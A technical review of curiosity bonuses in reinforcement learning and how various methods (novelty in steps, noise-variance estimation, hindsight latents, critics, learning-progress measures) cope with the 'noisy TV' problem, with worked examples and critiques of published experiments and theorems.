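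The designer has to know beforehand what matters. Suppose the agent fetches a key and has to carry it back to a door it has already passed. Every position on the way back is familiar, so the bonus is low even though the agent has never been there with the key. Adding "has the key" to what the agent counts solves the problem, but only if the designer knows that keys are important. A code displayed on the screen would pose the same problem, because the agent would earn the same bonus whether it read the code or looked away.

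An agent could instead learn which parts of the scene it controls, but the button problem then returns, because a screen that changes when the agent presses a button looks like something it controls. *RIDE* partly addresses this by rewarding actions that change the agent's learned features a lot, and reducing the reward for states it has visited often in the current episode. Experiments that removed parts of the method showed that the combination was important. For the colour-changing ball, the reduction should stop the agent from repeating the action for ever, but again only if there are few colours.

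### Measure novelty in steps

Savinov and colleagues reward observations that are many steps away from everything the agent has seen in the current episode, regardless of how different they look. A new television channel does not qualify, even if it looks nothing like the last one, because it is only one button press away.

The agent doesn't have a map, so a network learns to judge distance from the agent's own experience. Pairs of observations at most k steps apart serve as examples of "near", and pairs much further apart as examples of "far". At the start of an episode the memory is empty. At each step, the network compares the current observation with every stored one and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means near. The bonus is

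α(β − C)

where C summarises the scores, and α and β are constants. The obvious choice for C is the highest score, but a single mistake by the network could then cancel the bonus, so the researchers used the 90th percentile. An observation enters the memory only if its bonus is above a threshold. Otherwise the observation from one step earlier would always be in the memory, and nothing would ever count as far away.

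In principle, this removes the reward for pressing the button, whether the screen has one bit or a million. In mazes with no task reward, the agent covered at least four times as much ground as an agent with inverse-dynamics features. The agent with inverse-dynamics features had learned to keep firing its weapon in the same family of mazes. With a very sparse task reward, the new agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the other.

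The method assumes that an observation's value depends on how many steps away it is, so the agent earns little for reading a code on the wall beside it. The network can also misjudge distance, because its training labels are based on the time that passed between two observations, not the shortest route between them. If an agent stands in front of a screen for a long time, it produces pairs of images labelled "far", although a single button press might lead from one to the other. Because the memory is emptied after every episode, a familiar corridor earns a bonus again in the next one, so the bonus does not fade over training as a count-based bonus does.

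Random delays can also mislead a bonus based on distance in time. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines one such bonus, ETD, which rewards the agent for being far in time from the nearest state it has already visited in the episode. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between two branches with the same layout. It moves down one level at every step on the left, while on the right it stays where it is with probability 0.9, so each level takes ten steps on average. The agent rewarded by ETD chose the right-hand branch, even though there was nothing more to find there, because the delays made its states seem further apart.

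C-TeC compares the present with the future rather than the past. One encoder summarises the current state and action, and another summarises a later state. Training moves the two summaries closer together when the later state followed in the same trajectory, and further apart when the pair is random. The bonus is the distance between the summary of the present and that of a state the agent later reached, so the agent earns more when its future was hard to predict. Noise that changes independently at every step doesn't help match the present with its future, so training doesn't push the encoders to retain it.

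Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a region of random colours. The agent covered all the states, so the noise did not trap it. They compared its coverage with the maximum possible, not with that of other agents in the same grid, so the result doesn't show how strongly the noise would have trapped others.

The argument about fresh noise doesn't cover a picture that stays on the screen until the next press. Such a picture does help to match a present with its near future, so the encoders have a use for it, and pressing the button makes that future harder to foresee. Random movement is a more serious gap. With ideal encoders, the expected bonus is

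−KL(later states given this state and action ‖ later states overall)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the highest possible bonus is zero, which the agent gets when its present state and action say nothing about where it will end up. A teleporter that sent the agent to random places it already knew would have nearly that effect. C-TeC can therefore ignore randomness in what the agent sees and still be drawn to randomness in where the agent goes.

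## Estimate the noise and subtract it

A designer can keep the whole observation as the prediction target and correct the bonus instead. If the agent knew the variance of an outcome, it could subtract that variance from the squared error and get a bonus only for what it can still learn. Its bonus on the coin tile would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while its bonus in the corridor, where nothing is random, would still be the full squared error.

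In practice the agent has to estimate the noise from the same experience that trains its model. Most of the differences between these methods, and most of their failures, come from how they make that estimate.

### Predict the spread as well as the outcome

Aleatoric mapping agents, which Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) present in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, use a network with two outputs. For each number x in the next observation, one output gives an expected value p and the other a variance v. Both depend on the current state and action. The training loss for that number is

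loss = (x − p)² / v + λ log v

A larger v reduces the first term, so the network can lower its loss on an unpredictable outcome by predicting a large variance. The second term stops the network from treating everything as noise by penalizing large variances, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty.

On the coin tile, with λ = 1 and p already at 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whichever digit comes up. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.20 at v = 0.10, −0.39 at v = 0.25 and −0.19 at v = 0.50. Training therefore moves v towards 0.25, the true variance.

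The bonus, added up over all the numbers in the observation, is

bonus = (x − p)² − w × v

where the weight w is normally 1. While the variance estimate is only 0.10, the tile still pays a false bonus of 0.15 per step. If the estimate never improved, staying on the tile for ever would be worth 15 at a discount factor of 0.99, far more than the corridor. When the estimate reaches 0.25, the false bonus vanishes. With w = 2, which the researchers used for video games, the bonus on the tile falls to −0.25, so the agent has a reason to leave.

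Action-triggered noise is no harder to handle in principle, because the variance depends on the action. For a tile with a button, the network can learn a variance of 0.25 for pressing the button and zero for waiting.

The loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ, so the choice of λ can make the noise estimate too low or too high. With λ = 10, the estimate for the tile settles at 0.025, and the agent keeps a false bonus of 0.225, almost the full prediction error. With λ = 0.1, the estimate settles at 2.5, ten times too high. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their grid worlds and clipped the bonus to between 0 and 1 to compensate for possible overestimates.

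Clipping negative bonuses to zero can reward the agent for noise even when the variance estimate is correct. A fair coin doesn't show this effect, because its squared error is always 0.25, the same as its variance. But suppose the tile shows a 1 only one time in ten. The best prediction is 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.81 when a 1 comes up and 0.01 otherwise, or 0.09 on average. Subtracting the correct variance of 0.09 leaves bonuses of 0.72 and −0.08, which average to zero. Clipping raises that average to 0.072, which is 80% of the average bonus with no correction. In an image with many independent pixels, these variations in error largely cancel out. A designer who clips the bonus should still check that it averages close to zero on a known source of noise.

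### Which agents the television trapped

The first test used the pairs of handwritten digits described earlier, in which an image of a 1 precedes a random digit. The two-output network assigned a high variance to the random pairs, and their bonus fell to that of the predictable pairs.

The researchers then put agents in MiniGrid worlds with four or six rooms. An action called "done", which otherwise had no effect, filled about half of the next observation with random values. Over five runs per method, they counted the distinct states each agent visited. The noise hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent, but the ordinary prediction-error agent explored far less. Random network distillation explored well without the noise and poorly with it. An agent that rewarded disagreement among several models coped with the noise.

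The agent that rewarded disagreement did less well in the video games Mario and Space Invaders. In these tests, the agents trained on the curiosity bonus alone, and an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph, tiled to fill the screen. The aleatoric mapping agent clearly outperformed all the others. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that random network distillation and disagreement both fail when a trap contains enough new images. When they replaced the photographs in Mario with random pixels, only the aleatoric mapping agent did not fail badly, and disagreement did considerably worse than with photographs.

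Without a television, the aleatoric mapping agent did no better than an ordinary agent predicting pixels, and both did worse than agents using random network distillation or inverse-dynamics features. In Bank Heist, unpredictable banks and bombs trap an agent that uses inverse-dynamics features alone. An agent that combined those features with variance prediction avoided the trap, and its car covered more of the maze.

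The method's performance depends on λ. The table shows the number of new states for MiniGrid and the furthest distance reached for Mario. The weight w was 1 in MiniGrid and 2 in Mario.

| Game | λ | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 10 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario | 0.1 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 10 | 1,092 | 451 |

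In Mario, a designer who tuned λ without the television would choose 10, which performs worst of the three values when the television is present. In MiniGrid, the mathematically natural value of 1 left the agent almost completely stuck. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict high variances. Designers therefore need to tune λ in an environment with noise similar to what the agent will encounter. Even then the result may not carry over, since aleatoric mapping agents did poorly in some later tests.

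### Explain the outcome in hindsight

An agent can check whether it can explain an outcome once the random part is known, instead of predicting how much the outcome varies. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on a hidden die. Someone bets on six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but if they know the rules, they can infer that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact, the loss is no surprise, and they would learn nothing about the game from further bets.

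Their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, represents the random part by a list of numbers Z, and uses three networks to learn it:

- A generator produces Z from the state, the action, the outcome and some random noise of its own.
- A reconstructor predicts the outcome from the state, the action and Z. Its squared error is the bonus.
- A comparison network learns to match each Z with the state and action it came from, choosing among Zs from other steps. If it does better than chance, Z contains information about the state or action, and training penalises the generator.

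On the coin tile, Z comes to contain the digit, so the reconstructor can predict the digit perfectly and the bonus falls to zero. In the corridor, the state and action already determine the outcome, so Z adds no information. The reconstructor has to learn to predict the outcome from the state and action, and the agent earns the usual bonus there until it does.

This works only if training makes Z both explain the outcome and stay independent of the state and action. If Z didn't have to be independent, it could simply copy the next observation. The reconstructor would then have no error anywhere, even in parts of the corridor the agent had never visited, and curiosity would disappear. If Z didn't have to explain the outcome, nothing would make it contain the digit, so the reconstructor's error would never fall and the agent would keep getting reward from the tile.

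Z must be independent of the agent's location and action. If Z is a coin flip on the tile, it must also be a coin flip in the corridor, or the agent's location could be inferred from it. This is why the generator needs its own source of noise. Noise triggered by an action can also meet the condition. The digit changes only when the agent presses the button, but the tile can be described as a coin that flips at every step, with the button deciding only whether the result appears. The coin flip is then independent of the action. Jarrett and colleagues use a general result that such a description exists for any environment. They also prove that the bonus falls to zero everywhere the agent goes if the networks can represent the right answers and training finds them.

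Adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore, the prediction-error agent that got stuck in the small maze, let it explore the maze fully under every kind of noise, though it took slightly longer when random pixels could cover any frame. Random network distillation handled the drifting blocks but did worse with the random pixels, which formed an entire layer of fresh noise, so the images hardly ever repeated. It did very badly when the agent could trigger the pixels by doing nothing.

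The results with sticky actions are the strongest evidence for the method. In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress, while the hindsight agent discovered most of the rooms, with or without the game's points in its reward. Without sticky actions, it explored as well as BYOL-Explore. Each setting had three runs. On ten Atari games that are hard to explore, again with sticky actions, adding hindsight improved the score in the large majority, but each game had only one run.

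Sticky actions still make a game harder for an agent that can handle the noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, they reduced the number of rooms discovered by about 25% and the average score per episode by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues explain that the room count includes every room found during training, while the score depends on surviving in each episode. An agent that cannot reliably time its jumps dies more often.

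They also report much higher scores in Bank Heist, but a higher score there may not mean more exploration. In the earlier version of their paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the trapped agent earned a high score by accident, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Its coverage of the maze fell as its score rose. Jarrett and colleagues argue that an agent must rob banks for fuel to explore new cities, so score and exploration rise together. The two groups used different agents and could both be right, but counting the places visited would measure exploration more directly.

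Designers have to guess the size of Z, since they rarely know how much randomness an environment contains. If Z is too small, it cannot hold all the noise, and the rest can still trap the agent. A Z that is too large may be harder to keep independent and may slow learning. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers in all their experiments, without tuning.

To test whether Z contained more than the noise, they trained a network to predict outcomes from Z alone. Its error was higher than that of a network using the state and action, and a network using all three had the lowest error. They concluded that some predictable information leaked into Z but that training removed much of it. Even a small leak could matter in this game, because the room number alone determines much of the picture.

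### Subtract the error that will remain

Curiosity-Critic, the method Bhaskara and Wang tested in their grid of learnable and random cells, subtracts an estimate of the error that will be left when training is over. A small network called the critic learns this estimate alongside the world model. At each time step:

1. The world model predicts the outcome, and the agent measures the error.
2. The agent trains the world model on the outcome it observed.
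3. The agent measures the updated model's error on the same outcome and trains the critic to predict that error from the state and action.
4. The critic gives its new estimate for this state and action.
5. The bonus is the error from step 1 minus the estimate from step 4.

The learning algorithm then uses the bonus to update the policy.

The formula comes from a broader reward, equal to the total drop in the model's error, after each training step, over everything the agent has visited so far. This reward would fall if the model forgot an old place, but computing it would mean running the model over the agent's entire history at every step.

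Most of that calculation cancels out. Suppose the agent visits place A and then place B. Training on A turns model 0 into model 1, and training on B turns model 1 into model 2. The first reward is the fall in A's error from model 0 to model 1. The second is the fall in the errors of both A and B from model 1 to model 2. When the two rewards are added, A's error under model 1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

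(A's error under model 0 − A's error under model 2) + (B's error under model 1 − B's error under model 2)

Each visit therefore contributes the model's error at that visit minus its error at the end of training. The cancellation works for any number of visits, as long as the sum does not discount later rewards. Since the final model is not available during training, Bhaskara and Wang substitute the error of a fully converged model, averaged over possible outcomes, and use the critic to estimate it. This substitution gives up part of the original aim, because it assumes that the converged model has forgotten nothing.

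Older rewards correspond to cruder estimates of the remaining error. Setting the estimate to zero gives the plain prediction-error bonus, which is correct only if the model will eventually predict everything perfectly. Using the error after one training step as the estimate rewards one-step improvement, a simple form of learning progress.

One-step improvement is noisy, and it can be misleading even on average. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 on the coin tile, the flip comes up 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.6. The squared error on that flip drops from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.09 although the model has learned nothing useful. A critic that matched its training target exactly would output 0.16 and produce the same false bonus. With a smaller training step, from 0.5 to 0.51, the false bonus is only about 0.01. The critic's advantage comes from averaging over many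 visits and generalizing to similar places.

Both effects appeared in the grid. Bhaskara and Wang compared a neural-network critic with one that kept a separate running average for each cell, and with an ideal version that knew the true noise level. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and the share of time agents spent in the learnable half late in training.

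| Bonus | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, from pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Random network distillation, from position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, running averages | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
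| Critic, true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The world model also learned fastest with the neural critic. Its error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation from position and 34,400 for one-step improvement. Within 400 steps, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level, long before the world model had finished learning. This supports the idea that learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it.

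Time in the learnable half does not explain all the results. The agent that counted visits spent more time there than the randomly moving agent, yet its model was much worse. The critic with running averages spent only 32% of its time there late in training, yet it had the second-best model among methods without privileged knowledge. The results may also depend on how evenly the agents visited the learnable cells and how much their models forgot between visits.

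The grid is also an easy case for subtraction. When the model predicts 0.5 for each of the 200 random pixels, its error is the same at every visit, whatever the pixels show. Bhaskara and Wang clip negative bonuses to zero and treat them as temporary estimation errors, but the problem that clipping causes with a biased coin cannot appear in a grid of fair coins. They note that random movement did well partly because the grid had no obstacles and the agent started next to the learnable half. They have not yet tested the method in larger environments, and they did not compare it with aleatoric mapping agents or Curiosity in Hindsight.

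### When the noise estimate is wrong

All of these methods have to learn the noise before they can remove it. Until then the agent receives false bonuses, though their total can be small. If the variance estimate for the coin tile starts at zero and halves its distance from 0.25 at each step, the false bonuses add up to 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. But the agent receives false bonuses again for every new source of noise, unless its estimate carries over from similar ones. Curious agents seek out unfamiliar data, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates may become unreliable there.

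A noise estimate that is too low tends to correct itself, because the false bonus draws the agent back and each visit provides more data about the noise. Bhaskara and Wang describe this loop as an advantage of training the critic and the policy together. But if the estimate is too high and wrongly marks a learnable corridor as noisy, the bonus there falls to zero or below, and the agent stays away and doesn't collect the data that would correct the mistake. Taking some random actions helps, and the agents in the grid did so 30% of the time.

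Variance estimates can easily be high early in training because the network fits its own errors, whatever their cause. Suppose that after the first pass through the corridor, the variance estimate has risen to match the error of 1. On the second pass the error is 0.5 and the bonus is −0.5, even though more learning could remove the remaining error. Real networks adjust more gradually, but the risk grows if the variance output learns much faster than the prediction. In the grid, the critic's estimate for the learnable cells also rose for roughly the first 500 steps, then fell as the world model improved.

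The mistake can become permanent if the model stops improving. If poor training leaves a model predicting 0.9 on the fair coin tile, the variance estimate settles at 0.41 and the average bonus is zero, even though better training could remove 0.16 of the error. The tile that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 causes a similar problem when the model isn't given the previous digit. Its variance estimate settles at 0.25, a well-fitted critic predicts an error of about the same size, and the hidden variable Z can contain the digit, so the agent loses interest in the tile even though it is perfectly regular.

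Jarrett and colleagues see a benefit in Z's ability to absorb errors caused by a weak model, because those errors could otherwise trap the agent. As with the critic, this is a reasonable tradeoff when the model is fixed. A designer who can still improve the model should log the original prediction error as well as the corrected bonus, and compare the noise estimate with the variance measured by repeating an action in a simulator. If the estimate is well above the measured variance, the agent is treating something it could learn as noise, and if it is well below, the agent is still being rewarded for noise.

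## Reward improvement instead of error

An agent can also remove noise from its bonus without estimating how large the noise is, by comparing two versions of its own model. The bonus is then the learning progress between them:

learning progress = error of the old model − error of the new model

On an outcome that neither version has trained on, the variance adds the same amount to both expected errors and cancels. That leaves only the two versions' squared gaps from the best prediction, μ:

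expected learning progress = (μ − old prediction)² − (μ − new prediction)²

In the corridor, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, so the bonuses are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. On the coin tile, a model that already predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25 before and after training, so the agent gets no bonus on average. If the model starts at 0.9, the agent gets a total bonus of 0.16 while the prediction moves to 0.5, and nothing after that. The agent left the corridor after two passes with a prediction-error bonus, but the improvement bonus gives it a reason to stay until it has learned the corridor.

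### Testing on the sample just learned

The simplest measure of progress is one-step improvement, which compares the error on an observation before and after training on it. It keeps rewarding the agent at the coin tile, because training on a flip lowers the error on that same flip. For example, if a 1 moves the prediction from 0.50 to 0.55, the squared error on that flip falls from 0.2500 to 0.2025 and the agent receives a reward of 0.0475. But the model has become slightly worse, because its expected error on the next flip has risen from 0.2500 to 0.2525.

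This false bonus is the old prediction-error bonus in another form. If training moves the prediction a fraction a of the way towards the outcome, the error that remains is (1 − a)² times what it was, so

bonus = (2a − a²) × squared error

In the example, a is 0.1 and the factor is 0.19. If a is the same everywhere, the agent ranks all places exactly as a prediction-error agent would. Each pass through the corridor halves the error, so the factor there is 0.5. With that factor, the tile yields a bonus of at least 0.125 per step indefinitely, and the agent again leaves the corridor after two passes. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the real bonuses along with the false ones.

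Measuring the new model's error on outcomes it has not yet trained on avoids this problem. For the model whose estimate moved from 0.50 to 0.55, the next flip gives either an apparent improvement of 0.0475 or an apparent worsening of 0.0525, and these nearly cancel on average. The methods below differ mainly in how they make the comparison fair and average out such swings.

### Regions of similar experience

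According to Schmidhuber (2010), the 1991 reward for improvement was followed in 1995 by a reward for changes in the agent's beliefs. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) criticised the 1991 formula for comparing the error just before and just after a single experience. They warned that chance fluctuations could distort the result and that the formula would fail for a model that memorises each example immediately. Such a model has a = 1 in the equation above, so the agent's reward equals the full prediction error.

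Averaging over time is the obvious correction, but it creates another problem if the agent averages all its activities together. When an agent steps from the coin tile into a corridor it already knows, its error drops from 0.25 to zero even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues expected a robot with this kind of reward to concentrate on switching between activities.

Their own method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within a region of similar experience. It works as follows:

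1. The robot stores every experience, starting with a single region that covers everything.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the robot splits it in two, choosing the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as alike as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The learning progress in a region is the average of about 25 errors as it stood 15 errors ago, minus the same average now.
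5. The robot usually picks the action that leads to the region with the most recent progress, and sometimes acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds at a toy and had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stop, so that the distance depended on how the robot then drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds that made the toy jump, then moved on to the harder ones that made it stop. It seldom made the sounds that led to random movement.

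Over 100 repetitions, the robot learned the harder part about 2.6 times faster than one acting at random. It was slower at first because it spent its early steps on the easy sounds, and it overtook the random robot only after about 3,000 actions, so a short test could have led a designer to reject the method. The task was also made easier because a single number, the pitch, separated noise from everything else. Even so, the robot's first split only set the easy sounds apart, and it needed another to isolate the random ones. The right boundaries are much harder to find in a camera image.

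### An estimate with guarantees

*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) connected learning progress to algorithms with proofs of efficiency. One of these, R-MAX, assumes that an action in a given state brings the largest possible reward until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times, then treats it as known. The number of tries that guarantees accuracy can be very large, and it exceeds a million in the paper's example of a world with ten states and five actions.

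They replace the fixed number with a measurement. For each state and action, the agent fits one model to all the outcomes it has recorded and another to all but the last k, with k = 10 in the experiments. It scores both by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means predicting each outcome with a model trained on the others. No model is ever scored on an outcome it has trained on, so this avoids the trap of the single sample. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the last ten tries helped. The agent then adds a safety margin, because a small estimate may be luck:

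ζ = estimated progress + α × spread of the individual scores

The spread is the standard deviation, and α is a constant. The modified R-MAX treats an action as unknown while ζ is above a threshold. A second algorithm instead adds a bonus that grows with ζ.

The theory assumes a finite, unchanging world and a model that records how often each outcome occurs. Under these assumptions, expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n² after n tries, and small expected progress implies an accurate model. Lopes and colleagues conclude that the modified R-MAX is efficient in the usual technical sense, meaning that, with high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is noticeably worse than the best one grows only polynomially with the size of the world. They call this a sanity check because they were mainly interested in worlds that break these assumptions.

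In a noisy world, the safety margin can stop the agent from ever marking an action as known. The proof shows that the agent has a good model of any action it marks as known, but not that it eventually marks every action. Suppose a tile shows a 1 one time in ten and a 0 otherwise. If the score is the negative logarithm of the probability, a 1 scores 2.30 and a 0 scores 0.11, so the spread settles at about 0.66 however often the agent looks. If the threshold is below 0.66α, the agent never finishes exploring the tile. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of tries would make the margin shrink toward zero. A fair coin would not reveal the problem, because both outcomes have the same score.

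The experiments averaged 20 runs in a world of 25 states, some with very unpredictable transitions. When R-MAX and a similar Bayesian algorithm had the right settings for each state, they found the best route in moderately fewer steps than the versions based on progress. With wrong settings, only the versions based on progress found it. Those versions also recovered when the effects of actions in one state changed after 900 steps, but the originals, which only count tries, could not.

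Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024), in *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, reproduced these results only in part. The original description left out details of the protocol, so they tried several interpretations and tuned the parameters for each. The advantage in a changing world makes sense, since a count doesn't measure whether predictions have got worse, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

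### Learning Progress Monitoring

Keeping lists of outcomes for each state is impossible when every camera image is different. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, uses a second neural network, the error model, to generalise across images. It predicts how large the dynamics model's error used to be in the same situation, measured as the logarithm of the mean squared error.

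1. The agent observes, acts, and measures the dynamics model's log error on the new observation.
2. It stores the transition in a large memory, and stores the observation, action and log error in a short queue that drops its oldest entries.
3. The bonus is the error model's prediction minus the log error just measured. It is zero until the queue is full.
4. The agent adds the weighted bonus to the task reward and updates its policy.
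5. Every N steps, it trains the dynamics model on the stored transitions and the error model on the queue.

At step 5 the queue holds errors the dynamics model made before this round of training, so until the next round the error model estimates the old error while the agent measures the new one. Curiosity-Critic also trains a network to predict errors, but it subtracts the error expected to remain after training instead of comparing with an earlier error.

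The agent calculates the bonus before the dynamics model trains on the new observation. Otherwise it would get a false bonus for having just learned that sample. On the fair coin tile, the old and new log errors are both −1.39, so the bonus is zero. On the tile that shows a 1 one time in ten, the error model settles at the average log error, −4.17. The bonus is then 0.44 for a 0 and −3.96 for a 1, and these cancel when weighted by frequency. As with subtracted noise estimates, clipping negative bonuses to zero would bring back the noisy-TV problem.

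Taking the logarithm makes the bonus depend on the proportional fall in error. Each pass through the corridor halves the error, which lowers the log error by 0.69 whether the error was 1 or 0.001, so the corridor's bonus doesn't fade while the halving continues. In practice a network's error stops falling at some point, but a designer may still want to add a small constant to the error before taking the logarithm, so that the agent doesn't chase improvements too small to matter.

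The queue also makes the comparison less exact than the name suggests. In a test on handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues updated the networks at every step and kept 100 errors in the queue, so the error model learned the average error of many past versions, not the error of the last one. This makes the signal steadier but adds some delay.

#### What the theorems prove

Hou and colleagues describe the bonus as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that a larger bonus always goes with more information. Their argument treats the model's parameters θ as uncertain. The agent starts with a prior distribution over them, sees data D, and ends with a posterior. The information gain, IG, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The theorem concerns the reward

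r = (average of log MSE(θ) over the prior) − log MSE(θ_D)

where MSE is the mean squared error on D, and θ_D is a setting that fits D at least as well as the posterior does on average. The maximum-likelihood setting, which fits best of all, meets this condition. A further assumption is that the log-likelihood of the data equals −c × log MSE(θ) plus a constant, for some positive c. The theorem then gives

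r ≥ IG / c

The likelihood assumption makes c × r equal to the log-likelihood at θ_D minus the average log-likelihood over the prior. The first term is at least the average log-likelihood over the posterior, by the choice of θ_D. The second is at most the log-probability of the data, by Jensen's inequality. Substituting these bounds shows that c × r is at least the information gain. Under the theorem, zero information gain also implies zero reward, and the converse holds if different parameter settings produce distinguishable errors.

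This inequality does not support the word "monotone". It guarantees that a large information gain brings at least a certain reward, but it allows a large reward for very little information. Suppose a model has only two possible parameter settings, and compare two places where the data favour the right one:

| | Prior probability of the right setting | How strongly the data favour it | c × reward | Information gain |
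|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.5 | about 22,000 to 1 | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Place B | 0.1 | about 55 to 1 | 3.6 | 1.58 |

Both places satisfy the theorem. The agent learns more than twice as much at place B but receives more reward at place A. The reward keeps growing as evidence against the wrong setting accumulates, while the information gain levels off once the agent is nearly certain which setting is right.

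A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. If the agent compared the new model with one old setting θ instead of an average, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. The proof relies on an old setting that fits the data better than θ_D, but no such setting exists if θ_D is the maximum-likelihood choice, which Hou and colleagues recommend. The error model may still help, since averaging steadies the reward, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs it.

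The theorems also don't exactly match the algorithm, which has no prior over parameters and averages over a queue of past errors. The reward in the theorem is never negative, but the algorithm's bonus on the biased tile is sometimes −3.96. The analysis also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, whereas a noisy TV is noisier than its surroundings. Hou and colleagues say that robustness is difficult to analyse without this noise assumption, so they rely on experiments, in which the method performed well despite noise. The case for the method therefore rests on those experiments and on the cancelling of the variance.

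### Small gains, slow starts and forgetting

The most practical objection to rewarding progress is that it is a small difference between two noisy numbers. On the biased tile, single squared errors are 0.81 or 0.01, so the difference between two of them typically differs from zero by about 0.34. The averaging that Oudeyer and colleagues used reduces this to about 0.05, which is still larger than the corridor's fifth bonus of 0.03. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent rewarded for one-step improvement ended up with a worse model than one that moved at random.

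Averaging over longer periods makes progress easier to detect, but it also keeps the agent in a place for a while after it has stopped learning there. By the 1/n² result, progress becomes hard to detect mainly where little remains to learn, so the agent usually loses little by missing it. In a large world, though, many small gains may add up to most of what the agent could know.

A second difficulty is that the error may take a while to start falling, even when the subject is learnable. If the error in a corridor stayed at 1 for the first twenty passes and only then began to halve, its early bonus would be zero, the same as the tile's. Something similar happened to the robot with the toy. Its first split left the learnable "stop" sounds in the same region as the random ones, and the error in that region rose. The error for the "stop" sounds began to fall only after random actions had added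 enough experiences for the region to split again. An agent that always followed its progress estimate might never have collected those experiences.

Other subjects are slow to learn because they depend on skills the agent doesn't have yet. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can't learn to repair a cupboard until it can handle tools. The robot should leave the cupboard alone at first but return to it later. Some random exploration, or a bonus for places it hasn't tried recently, gives it a chance to discover that it can now learn the repair.

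Forgetting causes the opposite problem. Suppose the model's error in a familiar corridor rises from zero to 0.5 while the agent is elsewhere. Relearning the corridor then earns a reward of up to 0.5, although the agent discovers nothing new. The agent isn't penalized for the rise because it happens while the agent is away. If a small network forgets each of two corridors while learning the other, an agent could go back and forth between them forever and keep earning reward. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to prevent forgetting, and Learning Progress Monitoring trains on stored transitions, which should reduce it.

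One reply is that an agent should be drawn to relearn what it has forgotten. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, go further and argue that a rise in error should attract the agent as much as a fall. A rise can mean that the model is forgetting or that the task has changed, and more practice would help in both cases. If learning progress counts a rise in error as negative, the agent avoids a place just when its model there has stopped working. The paper cites an experiment in which people's rate of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task.

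With the absolute value, chance rises and falls no longer cancel, so the agent again receives a bonus for random variation. With swings of about 0.05, the biased tile would give a bonus of around 0.04 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to 4 in the long run, while the whole corridor yields less than 1. A designer who needs to detect changes could reward a rise only when it is well outside the range that chance produces. Chartouny and colleagues also point out that learning progress has no single agreed formula, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

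### What people do

A psychology experiment inspired Hou and colleagues. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, a player saw a monster, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. The monsters' looks determined the answer in three families, by rules of increasing difficulty, while the answer in the fourth was random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players had 250 rounds in which they could choose the family themselves.

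The researchers modelled how attractive each family was as a weighted sum of the share of correct guesses in its last 15 rounds and the change in that share between the earlier and later of those rounds, which measures learning progress. For more than 70% of players, the two quantities together predicted choices better than either did alone. This held both for the 196 people told to learn as much as possible for a test and for the 186 who had no such goal.

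People with the goal of learning spent 36.92% of their time on the random family, which nobody could learn, compared with 23.43% for those without it. An even split would have been 25%. The people with the goal still learned slightly more on average. Ten and colleagues then picked out players whose choices mainly followed either their progress or their error, meaning how often they got a family wrong. Of those who followed progress, 64.29% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 34.98% of those who followed error. The researchers sorted these players by their behaviour rather than assigning them strategies, so better learners may simply have had more progress to follow.

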